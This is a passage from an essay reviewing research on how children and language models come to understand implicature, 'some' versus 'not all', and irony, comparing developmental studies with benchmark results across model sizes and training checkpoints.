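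Another result fits this suspicion. Four- and five-year-olds had about 2.7 times higher odds of choosing correctly when the child in the story had broken a moral rule, such as not hurting others, than when he had ignored a social rule or a parent's preference. A parent's anger is easier to predict after a moral offence, so children who relied on the situation would do better on those stories. Whether the tone of voice was flat or exaggeratedly cheerful made no difference to what children chose.

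Six- to eight-year-olds usually chose correctly, but by the end of an ironic sentence they were looking at both faces equally often. Adults looked at the faces in much the same way during irony as during literal criticism. So the literal meaning seems to compete for children's attention for some time after they start choosing correctly.

### Irony in the same sample as other abilities

Wilson and Katsos's storybook contained no irony, so its place in the sequence has to come from other experiments. Bernicot, Laval and Chaminaud (2007) set out to find the order in which children acquire several non-literal forms. The linguist Metin Özdemir describes their method in a review, Özdemir, in *Makale Eleştirisi / Article Review* (2012). Children aged about six, eight and ten saw sixteen comic strips with Disney characters and picked one of two endings on a touch screen. There were four strips for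 each form:

- Relevance implicature: "Should I mow the lawn?" is met with the reply that the nephews are taking a nap.
- Indirect request: someone remarks that cold air is coming from the window.
- Idiom: "change your tune".
- Sarcasm: "Should I open the parasol?" gets the answer "No, I really like getting sunburned."

The children found them progressively harder in that order, from relevance to sarcasm. When they had to explain their choices, the order changed to idioms, implicatures and then indirect requests. As in the Chinese data, the order in which children understand these forms therefore differs from the order in which they can explain them.

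Özdemir objects that the age groups nearly touch (the oldest "six-year-old" was seven years and eleven months), which matters for comparing ages but hardly for comparing the four forms. His other objection is that a child who doesn't understand an item still has to choose an ending. The parasol example raises a bigger problem, because to understand it a child has to connect sunburn with parasols, the same kind of step as connecting naps with lawnmowers, and then reject what the speaker literally said. If the other sarcastic items were built the same way, they required a relevance inference and a further step, so they could hardly have been easier than items that required only the inference.

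Peterson and colleagues placed sarcasm in a different sequence. They started from an existing scale of five theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether a child understands, in order of difficulty, that people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it, that people can hold false beliefs, and that they can hide what they feel. The sixth task was a story about a picnic. A boy promises a lovely sunny day, it rains on the food, and a girl says, "It's a lovely day for a picnic." The experimenter read this without special intonation and asked why the girl said it.

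Among 68 typically developing Australian children aged three to eleven, 31 percent passed the sarcasm task and 53 percent passed the hidden-emotion task. Both tasks asked for an explanation, so the comparison is fair. Of the 19 children who passed only one of the two, 17 passed hidden emotion. Fifty-nine of the 68 children fitted the six-step order perfectly, meaning they passed every task easier than the hardest one they passed. This is better evidence than a ranking of averages because it concerns individual children. But each child took the tasks only once, so the results don't track anyone acquiring the abilities in that order. They also don't show that understanding sarcasm depends on the earlier steps.

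Understanding of sarcasm did not rise steadily with age either. The sarcasm test was passed by 1 of 23 preschoolers (4%), 8 of 16 children aged six to seven and a half (50%), and 12 of 29 older children (41%). These results are noisy because the test used a single story.

The third ordering comes from Bosco and Gabbatore (2017), in *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts…*. They showed short videos to 120 Italian children aged three to eight and report that sincere communication (half of it indirect) was easiest, deceit harder and irony hardest. Their averages support only the claim that irony was hardest. On the spoken items, children aged about four scored 75 percent for sincere remarks, 34 for deceit and 15 for irony. Children aged six and a half to seven scored 79, 93 and 45, doing better on deceit than on sincere remarks. Irony scores were lowest at every age, but they combine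 understanding with production, and inventing an ironic remark on demand is hard for anyone.

None of these experiments tests relevance, "some" and irony in the same children. Bernicot and colleagues left out "some", and the Australian and Italian researchers compared irony with things other than relevance and "some". The developmental order of the three that people want to compare with language models therefore comes from combining separate samples.

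Across separate studies, whether children understand "some" as "not all" before they understand irony depends on the method. In two-picture tasks, "some" appears to come first, because British five-year-olds got 82 percent of the items with "some" right while Norwegian five-year-olds were at chance on irony. But Mognon and colleagues' review includes a method by which most eleven-year-olds still fail to interpret "some" as "not all". Chinese ten-year-olds recognized ironic criticism 83 percent of the time, so in that comparison irony comes first. Bernicot and colleagues provide stronger evidence that relevance comes before irony, although the design of the sarcastic items may have produced some of the gap.

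### Theory of mind and epistemic vigilance

The traditional explanation for why children understand irony late is that telling it from a lie takes second-order theory of mind, or thinking about thoughts about thoughts, which children begin to manage at around six. The timing fits this explanation, and the Australian scale loosely fits it too, since sarcasm came after false belief. Filippova and Astington also found that children with better second-order scores understood irony better, but once they controlled for age, vocabulary and memory, the contribution of those scores was modest and not always statistically reliable.

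In Bosco and Gabbatore's study, age explained 26 percent of the variation in children's irony scores. First-order theory of mind added only half a percentage point, and second-order theory of mind added nothing. This is weaker evidence against a role for theory of mind than it appears, partly because the second-order measure consisted of only two stories. Theory of mind also improves with age, and the regression entered age first, so any variation that both could explain was attributed to age.

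If children struggle with irony because they confuse it with lying, those who fail should mostly think the speaker is lying. Zhao and colleagues sorted the 280 answers that fell short of a good explanation and found that only 62 (22 percent) described Xiaohong as hiding her displeasure or avoiding open criticism. Most of those 62 came from children who had answered the first two questions correctly. Among children who had got both questions wrong, only 7 of 114 explanations were like this. These children far more often changed the story so that the praise made sense, for example by saying that Xiaohong had wanted to knock the house down anyway or that Xiaoming had made it more beautiful.

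(Older experiments disagree about this. Zhao and colleagues cite one in which 72 percent of children's responses to sarcasm counted as taking it for deception, and another in which sincere interpretations of missed sarcasm were about three times as common as lies. The first had asked directly whether the speaker wanted to be believed, which may have put the idea into children's heads.)

Mazzarella and Pouscoulous propose that children instead lack epistemic vigilance, the set of abilities people use to avoid being misinformed by checking what they hear against what they know and considering whether the speaker is competent and honest. A listener would need this vigilance for every step in understanding Nausicaa's remark, beginning with noticing that her words don't fit the facts. The invented facts in the Chinese data seem to reflect a lack of vigilance, since these children trusted the speaker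 over the story they had just been told.

The proposal would also explain a puzzle that Köder and Falkum raise. When a parent says in a joking voice, "Do not put on your shoes now", toddlers gleefully put them on. They know the parent doesn't mean it, years before they understand irony. Unlike irony, this game doesn't require them to rule out a lie or find a hidden criticism.

Spotting lies can't be enough to understand irony, however. In the Chinese study, 43 of the 48 youngest children understood a story about deception, but the same age group recognized ironic criticism only 42 percent of the time. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous can answer that irony asks for more, because the listener must exercise vigilance and also attribute it to the speaker. That is reasonable, but it again requires a thought about a thought, which makes their account hard to distinguish from the one it was supposed to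 improve on.

### Exposure to irony

Perhaps some children just haven't heard much irony. *Learning Irony in School* (Olkoniemi, Häikiö and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence from families. Pexman and colleagues (2009) found that how much irony children aged three to fifteen used correlated with how much their parents and siblings used, but not with the children's vocabulary or general cognitive ability. Banasik-Jemielniak and colleagues (2020) found that eight-year-olds understood irony better if their mothers used more of it with them. One of the Chinese ten-year-olds explained Xiaohong's remark by comparing it with something the child's mother had said about video games.

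These are correlations, and parents who use a lot of irony may differ from other parents in many ways. Familiarity with the speaker could also help children, even without extra exposure to irony. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* (Fanari, Melogno and Fadda, 2023) found that eight- and nine-year-olds understood sarcasm better when the conversational partner in the story was the mother.

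In the Australian study, Peterson and colleagues also tested 31 deaf children who had hearing parents and had learned to sign late, and 44 autistic children. The two groups were about the same age (nine on average), had similar language scores, and did about equally well on false belief, with 52 and 43 percent passing. But only one deaf child passed the sarcasm task, compared with ten autistic children, so understanding false beliefs evidently doesn't determine whether a child understands sarcasm. Late signers miss much everyday conversation, which would fit the exposure explanation. However, they were also worse at hidden emotion, so their difficulty wasn't specific to irony. An interpreter also had to translate the sarcastic remark into sign, which may have affected their results.

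### Teaching irony in a Finnish classroom

Experimenters can teach children about irony and measure the effect, though they can't control how much sarcasm children hear at home. Olkoniemi and colleagues did this with ten-year-olds in two Finnish schools. In each school, one class had a 45-minute lesson on irony and another had a lesson on reading. The irony lesson covered the contrast between words and situation, humour, tone of voice, and the people with whom one might use irony. The children practised an ironic voice in pairs and made up their own stories. Only about half of them said they had heard of irony before.

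The children read short stories before the lesson and again up to two weeks after it. In one, Emma comes home soaking wet without her raincoat, and her mother says, "It's great that you wore your rain gear!" The children then answered a yes-or-no question about whether Emma's mother was disappointed. The 41 children who had the irony lesson improved from 45 to 66 percent on such questions, about 16 percentage points more than the 34 in the comparison group, who went from 43 to 48 percent.

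At the start, the Finnish ten-year-olds did no better than chance, although Chinese children of the same age recognized ironic criticism 83 percent of the time. The main reason is probably that the Finnish children had to read the stories, without a voice or pictures to help them. They understood the facts in the stories, answering over 90 percent of the questions about them correctly.

The trained children stayed at 90 percent on the literal stories, in which Emma did wear her raincoat, so they hadn't simply learned to suspect every compliment. They could still have learned a rule of thumb, such as "praise after something bad means the opposite". The test stories all followed the same pattern, so the experiment can't distinguish this from a better understanding of speakers. The researchers also assigned whole classes, and they didn't do so at random, since the first class tested in each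 school became the comparison group. Differences between the four classrooms may therefore account for some of the effect.

Younger children can learn too. Olkoniemi and colleagues describe an experiment by Szücs and Babarczy (2017), who gave twenty children aged four to seven three individual sessions on interpreting ironic remarks. Their accuracy rose from 18 to 71 percent, while untrained children barely improved. Neither theory of mind nor language ability was related to the children's scores. The training stories closely resembled the test, which makes the 71 percent less impressive, but three sessions should not be enough to overcome a fixed limit on mental development.

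I think this makes children's lack of knowledge about irony the best-supported explanation for why school-age children fail to understand it, because it is the only explanation that anyone has tested by changing the supposed cause. It is less convincing for three-year-olds, because neither experiment included them. If this explanation is right, the late age at which children understand irony is a poor guide to when a language model will, since a model's training text contains plenty of sarcasm and plenty of explanations of it.

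The Finnish lesson improved the children's answers, but eye tracking showed no effect on how they read. By the second test, both groups had stopped rereading ironic sentences more than literal ones, presumably because they had come to expect irony. The children who had been taught still misunderstood about a third of the ironic remarks.

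## Comparisons between language models of different sizes

Irony was among the hardest tasks for language models in one of the first studies to compare models of different sizes.

### Seven tasks from 117 million parameters up

Hu and colleagues gave their seven models short stories with multiple-choice questions. In one irony story, two children are fighting in the back of a car, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The right answer is that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments. The literal answer is that he enjoys them, and two other options are distractors, such as that the air conditioning is cooling the car. In another task, speakers openly flout one of Grice's maxims. For example, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. Other stories contain indirect requests, such as when a wife points at a full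 bag of garbage and asks her husband whether he is going out. For comparison, 374 people answered nearly identical questions.

The three smallest models, which had between 117 million and about 350 million parameters, did no better than chance. Flan-T5 XL, with three billion parameters, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, beat chance on every task. Tk-Instruct, with 11 billion, beat chance on every task except flouted maxims. Models did worst on humor, irony and flouted maxims. In the humor task, even text-davinci-002 picked the punchline people preferred only 55 percent of the time.

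The jump in accuracy reported above one billion parameters could have occurred anywhere between 350 million and three billion, because no model tested was between those sizes. Flan-T5 passed the threshold for both indirect requests and irony at the XL size. These results therefore show that irony was harder than indirect requests, but can't establish whether it emerged later.

The models' mistakes look a little like developmental stages. The weakest models answered roughly at random, somewhat better ones chose the literal answer most often, and the best were mostly right and tended to choose the literal answer when they were wrong. Young children also tend to take irony literally. But the stages don't consistently follow model size, since a model with 250 million parameters chose literal answers most often while one with about 350 million answered roughly at random.

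It is also unclear how the larger models got their right answers. When Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remark and the question, performance fell most on irony and much less on indirect requests, for both people and models. Some requests ("I am getting cold") are so conventional that they can be understood without the story, so part of the gap between requests and irony may come from familiar phrases. When Hu and colleagues put the words of each story in random order, the three best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, including irony. A model may therefore have recognized irony from little more than words such as "fighting" and "pleasant" appearing near each other.

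### Implicatures tied to a word or to a context

None of the seven tasks tested "some", but *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) includes it among 600 exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. One exchange is almost the same as Alan and Barb's about the party, and a model passes it if it assigns a higher probability to "which means no" than to "which means yes". People averaged 86 percent on the test. Without worked examples, base models of up to 176 billion parameters scored around 60 percent or lower, and GPT-4 scored 82 percent.

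Under these conditions, only one family of models improved significantly with size. Among OpenAI's text-001 models, from smallest to largest, Ada scored 56.5 percent, Babbage 64.5, Curie 69.0 and Davinci 72.3. In another family, Cohere's Command, the version with six billion parameters scored 66 percent and the one with 52 billion scored 60. With one worked example, the larger version scored 73 percent and the smaller one 65. An example with a randomly chosen answer helped the larger version almost as much, so the worked example had apparently helped by showing it how to answer, not what the replies meant.

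Ruis and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people: 642 billion parameters for GPT-3, a base model, and 125 billion for Command, which had further training on instructions. Each estimate comes from a straight line fitted to only two models, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the fivefold difference suggests that the size at which a model reaches human level depends heavily on its training.

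The breakdown by type of implicature is the most useful part for the question of order. Ruis and colleagues labelled 47 items as generalised, meaning that the implicature is tied to a word and needs little context. For example, someone who is asked "You know all these people?" answers "Some." They labelled another 94 items as particularised, meaning that the implicature depends on the context. These are relevance implicatures like Barb's, as when someone turns down a nightcap by saying they have to get up early. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without worked examples, and the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

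| | Tied to a word | Tied to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 24 | 55 |
| Always "no" | 76 | 45 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 53 | 51 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 71 | 53 |
| Ada | 62 | 53 |
| Babbage | 72 | 56 |
| Curie | 69 | 66 |
| Davinci (001) | 79 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 72 |
| People | 92 | 83 |

The first two rows come from two versions of BlenderBot, a dialogue model. Their scores add up to 100 in nearly every category and hardly change with the wording of the prompt, so one version must have answered "yes" almost every time and the other "no". Since a reply like "Some" usually means no, the version that scored 76 on word-tied items was presumably the one that answered "no".

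A model can score above 71 on word-tied items by answering "no" to everything, so a score of 71 in the left-hand column does not show a fair grasp of "some". With one worked example, Ada scored 75 on word-tied items and 47 on context-tied ones, almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "no". The smaller models therefore provide no good evidence that understanding of "some" develops first.

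We can count a model as better than chance if it beats the best constant answer by ten points. This cutoff is arbitrary, but with so few items, smaller differences could easily be luck. By this standard, Curie passes on context-tied items, while no model before GPT-4 passes on word-tied ones. This matches the order seen in children, but the evidence is shaky because the larger Davinci falls below the cutoff on context-tied items. The order reverses if models are compared with human performance instead. GPT-4 comes within two points of people on word-tied items but falls 11 or 12 points short on context-tied ones.

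In the word-tied items, a question such as "You know all these people?" mentions "all" and makes it relevant, which children's tests often don't do. Children also do better with "some" when a test does this. Adults found the word-tied items easier than the relevance items too, so as models improve, they may simply be approaching the adult ranking.

In a newer test, models also did better on "some" than on conversational implicatures. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) used 46 remarks containing "some" from recorded phone calls, such as "Some places nail them for tax." Models were asked whether the implied statement, that not all places do, was true. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters matched people on these items. On conversational implicatures from real phone calls, models struggled to beat chance.

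However, models often answered correctly without seeing the remark or its context, because "not all places do this" is likely to be true of almost anything. The correct answer was also always "True", which favours models that tend to agree. But that tendency would have helped just as much on the conversational items, so it can't explain why models did better on the items with "some".

### Irony and sarcasm in BIG-bench

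BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, includes one task on implicatures and two on irony. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports scores on these tasks for models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, the largest being DeepMind's Gopher. Each model received five worked examples. On implicatures, models with up to 7.1 billion parameters scored between 50 and 54 percent, and Gopher scored 62 percent. On irony identification, the smaller models scored between 54 and 61 percent, and Gopher scored 70 percent. On SNARKS, a sarcasm task, no model scored above 50 percent.

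Scores on irony were therefore higher or lower than scores on implicature, depending on the irony task. Every score on irony identification is a multiple of 1/99, so the task apparently had only 99 items, and irony's eight-point lead could be due to chance.

The ability also appears at different points on the two irony tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which lists abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, reports that irony identification emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, but SNARKS only with PaLM, Google's model with up to 540 billion parameters. This difference may not reflect a size threshold for sarcasm, because the further training described in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) raised PaLM 540B's score on SNARKS from 69 to 86 percent without making the model any larger.

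PaLM also did the implicature task, scoring 64 percent with no worked examples and 92 percent with two, according to Ruis and colleagues. Their human participants scored 93 percent on the items this task shared with their own test. Judged by its score with examples, but not by its score without them, PaLM understood implicature about as well as people did while its understanding of sarcasm was still well short of perfect. Ruis and colleagues also think the task overstates models' ability, because its contributors removed exchanges they considered ambiguous, although people still got 72 percent of those right.

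### Newer models on the same stories

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested newer models on five of Hu and colleagues' tasks. In one condition, they asked only for the answer. In another, they first gave the model a short summary of Grice's theory and told it to reason using that theory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 25% expected from guessing.

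| Model | Indirect requests | Flouted maxims | Irony | Irony, with Grice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78 | 52 | 40 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 78 | 52 | 47 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76 | 61 | 64 | 72 |
| phi-4, 14 billion | 84 | 65 | 74 | 90 |
| GPT-4o mini (undisclosed) | 80 | 56 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-4o (undisclosed) | 93 | 76 | 69 | 92 |

All six models found indirect requests easier than irony, by between 10 and 38 points. This is the most consistent support for any part of the child order in these comparisons. Whether it supports "relevance before irony" depends on what one counts as relevance. Jane's remark about the latte makes the listener ask what coffee has to do with the question, just as Barb's remark about work does, and models found such items about as hard as irony. In four of the six models, flouted maxims were slightly easier than irony, and in the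 other two they were harder. (The task includes violations of other maxims too, so it isn't a pure test of relevance.)

The two Qwen models come closest to isolating the effect of size, since they belong to the same series. The larger model has twice as many parameters. It scored the same as the smaller one on indirect requests, but its irony score was 64 percent, up from 40. If understanding of indirect requests has levelled off while understanding of irony is still improving, that looks like a developmental sequence. However, this is only one pair of models, and the 125 irony problems probably contain only 25 different stories, because Hu and colleagues made five versions of each by shuffling the answers. The improvement therefore amounts to about six stories.

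Adding an explanation of Grice's theory to the prompt raised Llama's irony score by 23 points, nearly as much as Qwen gained by doubling in size. To check that the content of the theory mattered, Sato and colleagues also tried alternatives, including an invented theory in which anything said from less than 50 centimetres away is a command. None of them beat the real theories. This suggests that the smaller models already had some of the knowledge they needed for irony but weren't using it. The smallest size at which a model passes an irony test therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

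GPT-4o reached human level on irony only with the summary. Some of the answers still marked wrong may be reasonable. In one story that GPT-4o always got wrong, a teacher says of a new pupil who has done badly on her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The official answer is that the pupil isn't clever. Sato and colleagues think that even people might find this hard, and the teacher could sincerely believe the pupil is clever despite her exam result.

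Larger models also generally did better in other comparisons, with large exceptions. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-4o's interpretations matched people's on all three kinds of prompt tested, while GPT-3.5 did poorly on all three and Llama 2 was weakest on requests for direction and expressions of feeling. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024), which used dialogue from a Chinese sitcom, GPT-4 scored 94 percent, about the same as people. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 78.5 percent, while two with 13 billion scored below 50 percent. A difference of one billion parameters can't plausibly explain that gap, so most of it must come from differences in the models' training.

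### Other pairs of weak and strong words

Studies of scalar implicature usually test "some" and "all", which may give a misleading picture of scalar implicature as a whole. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but much less readily infer "the soup is not hot" from "the soup is warm". Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. A model that understood scalar implicature as people do would draw the inference often for some pairs of words and rarely for others.

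Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three sizes of Flan-T5, the largest with 780 million parameters, and three sizes of Qwen2, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The test used 60 pairs of words in 6,000 sets of sentences, and Cho measured the models' preferences in two ways. The first compared the probabilities each model assigned to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The second asked the model what it could conclude.

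When Cho tested models by asking them questions, larger Flan-T5 models usually drew more scalar implicatures than smaller ones, but larger Qwen2 models didn't, and sometimes drew fewer. Whether scalar implicature appears to improve with size can therefore depend on which family of models a researcher tests. The two kinds of measurement also agreed poorly, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.25 and some below zero.

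Higher scores aren't necessarily better here either. Cho counted every "not hot" as correct, although people often don't draw that inference, so a model with a perfect score would not behave like people. Differences between pairs are more informative, and these do seem to depend on model size. When Cho asked Flan-T5 about one conclusion at a time, the smallest version treated nearly all pairs alike, while the two larger ones distinguished between them much more.

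When Qwen2 had to choose between two conclusions, it came close to a perfect score in several cases. But the two smaller versions showed no variation across the 60 pairs. The pragmatic conclusion was always option 1, so a model that answered "1" every time would produce the same result. These scores therefore don't show that half a billion parameters are enough for scalar implicature.

### When large models see too much irony

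*Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) is the most detailed test of irony in large models. It compares ten large commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with 300 Chinese-speaking adults. Because all ten models are large, the results don't compare sizes, but they show how models handle irony at sizes far above the range in which Hu and colleagues found it difficult.

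In one of the ten basic stories, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera. Afterwards, Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." Guo and colleagues wrote 14 versions of each story, varying, for example, how well the evening went, from very well to disastrously, or whether Amy's listener was there. Participants rated how ironic the remark was. They also answered four questions about what Amy believed, what she wanted her listener to think, how the listener would react, and what Amy expected the listener to think.

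People judged irony correctly 74.6 percent of the time and models 68.9 percent. On the other four questions, the models did better than people. For example, they were right 84 percent of the time about what the speaker expected the listener to think, compared with 76 percent for people. That question requires second-order theory of mind. The traditional explanation is that children fail to understand irony because they lack this ability, but that can't be why these models misjudge irony.

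The models were mostly too quick to call a remark ironic. When Cathy sang off-key in one solo but Amy sang well, the models' average irony rating was already above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's ratings rose gradually and reached only 0.85 when the audience booed. Guo and colleagues also separated sensitivity, the ability to tell ironic remarks from others, from the tendency to answer "ironic" when in doubt. The models were at least as sensitive as people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.07, compared with 1.42 for people. Whether these models had reached human level on irony therefore depends on whether one measures accuracy or sensitivity.

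The clearest failures involve lies. In one version, Amy makes the same remark to a strict director who may fire her for mistakes, and the story says that she doesn't want to be blamed. The models identified her wish to be believed even more clearly than people did, but lowered their irony ratings much less. Children tend to make the opposite mistake and take irony for a sincere remark or a lie. These models seem to react mainly to the conflict between the remark and the facts, which occurs in both irony and lying.

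### The child order by model size

The table lists the smallest models for which these studies give good evidence of each ability. The entries come from different tests, so the rows can't be compared directly.

| | Clearly better than chance | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Flan-T5 XL, 3 billion, on indirect requests (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-4, undisclosed size, reasoning step by step about context-tied replies (Ruis and colleagues) |
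| Scalar | No clear threshold, because constant answers can explain small models' scores | Gemma 3, 27 billion, on "some" in phone calls (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) |
| Irony | Flan-T5 XL, 3 billion, on stories (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, undisclosed size, with a summary of Grice (Sato and colleagues) |
| All three in the same models | No study | No study |

The left-hand column gives no evidence that models acquire these abilities in the same order as children. Relevance and irony have the same entry, which comes from a comparison that tested no models between 350 million and three billion parameters. The cell for scalar implicature is effectively empty because, although larger models interpret "some" correctly more often, nobody has shown at what size they start to do so for the right reason.

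In the right-hand column, implicatures from "some" come before relevance implicatures, if anything, and both tests that include the two kinds show this order. In Ruis and colleagues' data, GPT-4 came close to human scores without written-out reasoning on replies whose implied meaning depends on particular words. On replies whose implied meaning depends on context, it scored 72 percent without written-out reasoning and 82 percent with it, compared with 83 percent for people. Even this order may not be stable, since *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" literally.

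These entries cannot show whether "some" comes before irony. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4o, but phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored within two points of it on irony when given the same summary of Grice. That would put irony at a smaller size than the 27 billion parameters listed for "some". However, one test used short stories with four options and the other used true-or-false questions about phone calls, so the comparison is weak evidence for either order.

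The ordering of relevance before irony has the best support, but only as a ranking by difficulty, and only if indirect requests count as relevance. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 24 points higher on indirect requests than on irony when Sato and colleagues asked only for an answer, but 3 points higher when they gave it the summary of Grice.

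## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

Checkpoints of one model are closer to a growing child than models of different sizes are, because only the amount of training changes while the model's size, training text and objective stay the same. Researchers can also test a checkpoint as often as they like without affecting what the model learns next, whereas children learn from the tests themselves. In the Finnish experiment, even the children who had had no lesson on irony apparently expected it by the second session.

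Few researchers have taken advantage of this. According to *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025), most researchers test only finished models and compare them with adults, partly because developers rarely release checkpoints. The main exceptions are two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, which supply most of the evidence.

### Forty-eight copies of GPT-2

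Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, set the pattern for this kind of research. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch on the same Wikipedia articles, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text. Every 100 training steps, they tested each copy on 96 probes, which are sets of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A copy got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

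By the end of training, all the copies were above chance on 64 of the 96 probes. For each copy, Evanson and colleagues ranked these 64 by how many steps the copy needed to reach 90 percent of its own final accuracy on each probe. The rankings of any two copies correlated at 0.743 on average, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings produced a correlation that high (p < 0.001). So the copies learned grammar in roughly the same order, despite their different starting points.

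Evanson and colleagues distinguish sequential learning, in which a harder skill starts to improve only after the easier ones are in place, from parallel learning, in which all skills improve from the start but at different speeds. They sorted the 64 probes into early, middle and late groups and found that the models learned in parallel rather than sequentially, with 95 percent of the probes already improving within the first 300 steps.

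This matters for any claim about stages. Two abilities that start together and improve at different speeds will cross a pass mark one after the other, exactly as they would if the second had been waiting for the first. A psychologist who tests children at three, four and five sees only who has crossed the mark. Frequent checkpoints show the whole curve, and in this case the curves give no sign that the later skills had to wait for the earlier ones. (They don't rule out every kind of dependence, since a half-learned skill could still help with another half-learned skill.)

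### Why 46 matches count as one

For the comparison with children, Evanson and colleagues used data from Friedmann and colleagues (2021), who had collected samples of everyday speech from 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to just under six years. A child got credit for a structure if it appeared anywhere in their sample. Simple sentences came first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang".

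Only three of the children's structures had a good counterpart among the probes. All three probes tested subject-verb agreement, one in a simple sentence, one in a question, and one across a relative clause. If a probe counts as learned once accuracy passes 55 percent, 46 of the 48 copies learned the three in the same order as children.

Evanson and colleagues put the probability of 46 learners all matching the children's order by chance at (1/6)^46, or about 1.6 × 10^-36. Three stages can come in six orders, so a learner that picked an order at random would match the children one time in six.

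But that calculation requires 46 independent learners, and these were near-identical models trained on the same text. The correlation of 0.743 shows that the copies mostly learn in the same order, whatever that order is. If GPT-2 happened to learn questions before simple sentences, 46 copies would probably have done so too. The repetition is good evidence that the copies are consistent with each other, but it counts as only one match with children, which had a one-in-six chance of happening anyway.

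Training another thousand copies wouldn't help rule out coincidence, but testing more stages would, because five stages can come in 120 orders and six in 720. The usual pragmatic sequence has only three stages (relevance, "some" and irony), which can come in six orders. A model that acquired them in the children's order would be interesting, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

The match is also weaker than it looks at the hardest stage. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", the verb agrees with "cat", but a model that matched it with the nearest noun, "lady", would also choose "is". In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Evanson and colleagues tested the two kinds of sentence separately. On mismatched sentences, where the two nouns differ in number, the copies never got above chance at the third stage and barely reached chance at the second. They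 had apparently passed the relative-clause probe by using something like the nearest-noun shortcut. A larger, publicly available GPT-2, trained on about 200 times as much text, got more than 75 percent of the mismatched sentences right, so this kind of model isn't permanently limited to the shortcut.

A model that matches a verb to the word next to it is doing something quite different from a child who says "the boy that I saw sang". A similar problem arose when small models were tested on "some", because always answering "no" earned a respectable score. In both cases, the test added a skill to the timeline that the model may not have had.

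Even a perfect match wouldn't explain why the order is the same. Simple sentences are easier to build than sentences with relative clauses, but they are also much more common, and Evanson and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations. In earlier work that they cite, a model learned rarer constructions later but needed fewer examples to learn them, which is some evidence that frequency isn't the only cause.

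### Absolute and relative thresholds

In Evanson and colleagues' ranking, agreement in simple sentences was, surprisingly, among the last things the copies learned, while a probe about long-distance questions was among the first. Yet in the comparison with children, simple sentences came first.

The child comparison counted a skill as learned once a copy reached 55 percent accuracy, while the ranking used 90 percent of whatever accuracy the copy eventually reached on that skill. If a copy ends up at 95 percent on simple sentences and 55 percent on a difficult probe, it has to reach 85.5 percent for simple sentences to count as learned, but only 49.5 percent for the difficult probe, which is slightly worse than guessing. A skill that the copy never acquires can therefore count as learned almost immediately. Evanson and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. It may also have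 inflated the correlation of 0.743, because copies that end up failing the same probes would all seem to learn them early.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared the two kinds of threshold directly, on a much wider range of models and skills. They followed ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of pretraining. The models did 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

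Copying and easy pronoun questions came first in nearly every model, followed by changes of case, word endings, translation, and then many harder tasks. When a skill counted as learned at 80 percent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was 0.64 for the least similar pair. This agreement is more impressive than agreement among 48 copies of GPT-2, because these models differed in size and were trained on different text.

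The agreement depends heavily on the threshold, however. The table shows what happened in a follow-up analysis with four definitions.

| A task counts as learned when the model reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50% of its own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of its own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

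Liu and colleagues think that the absolute thresholds are the meaningful ones, and their objection to relative thresholds is fair. A weak model whose best score on a task is 10 percent reaches half of that at 5 percent, when it can't do the task in any useful sense. An absolute threshold above chance marks the point at which the model can do the task.

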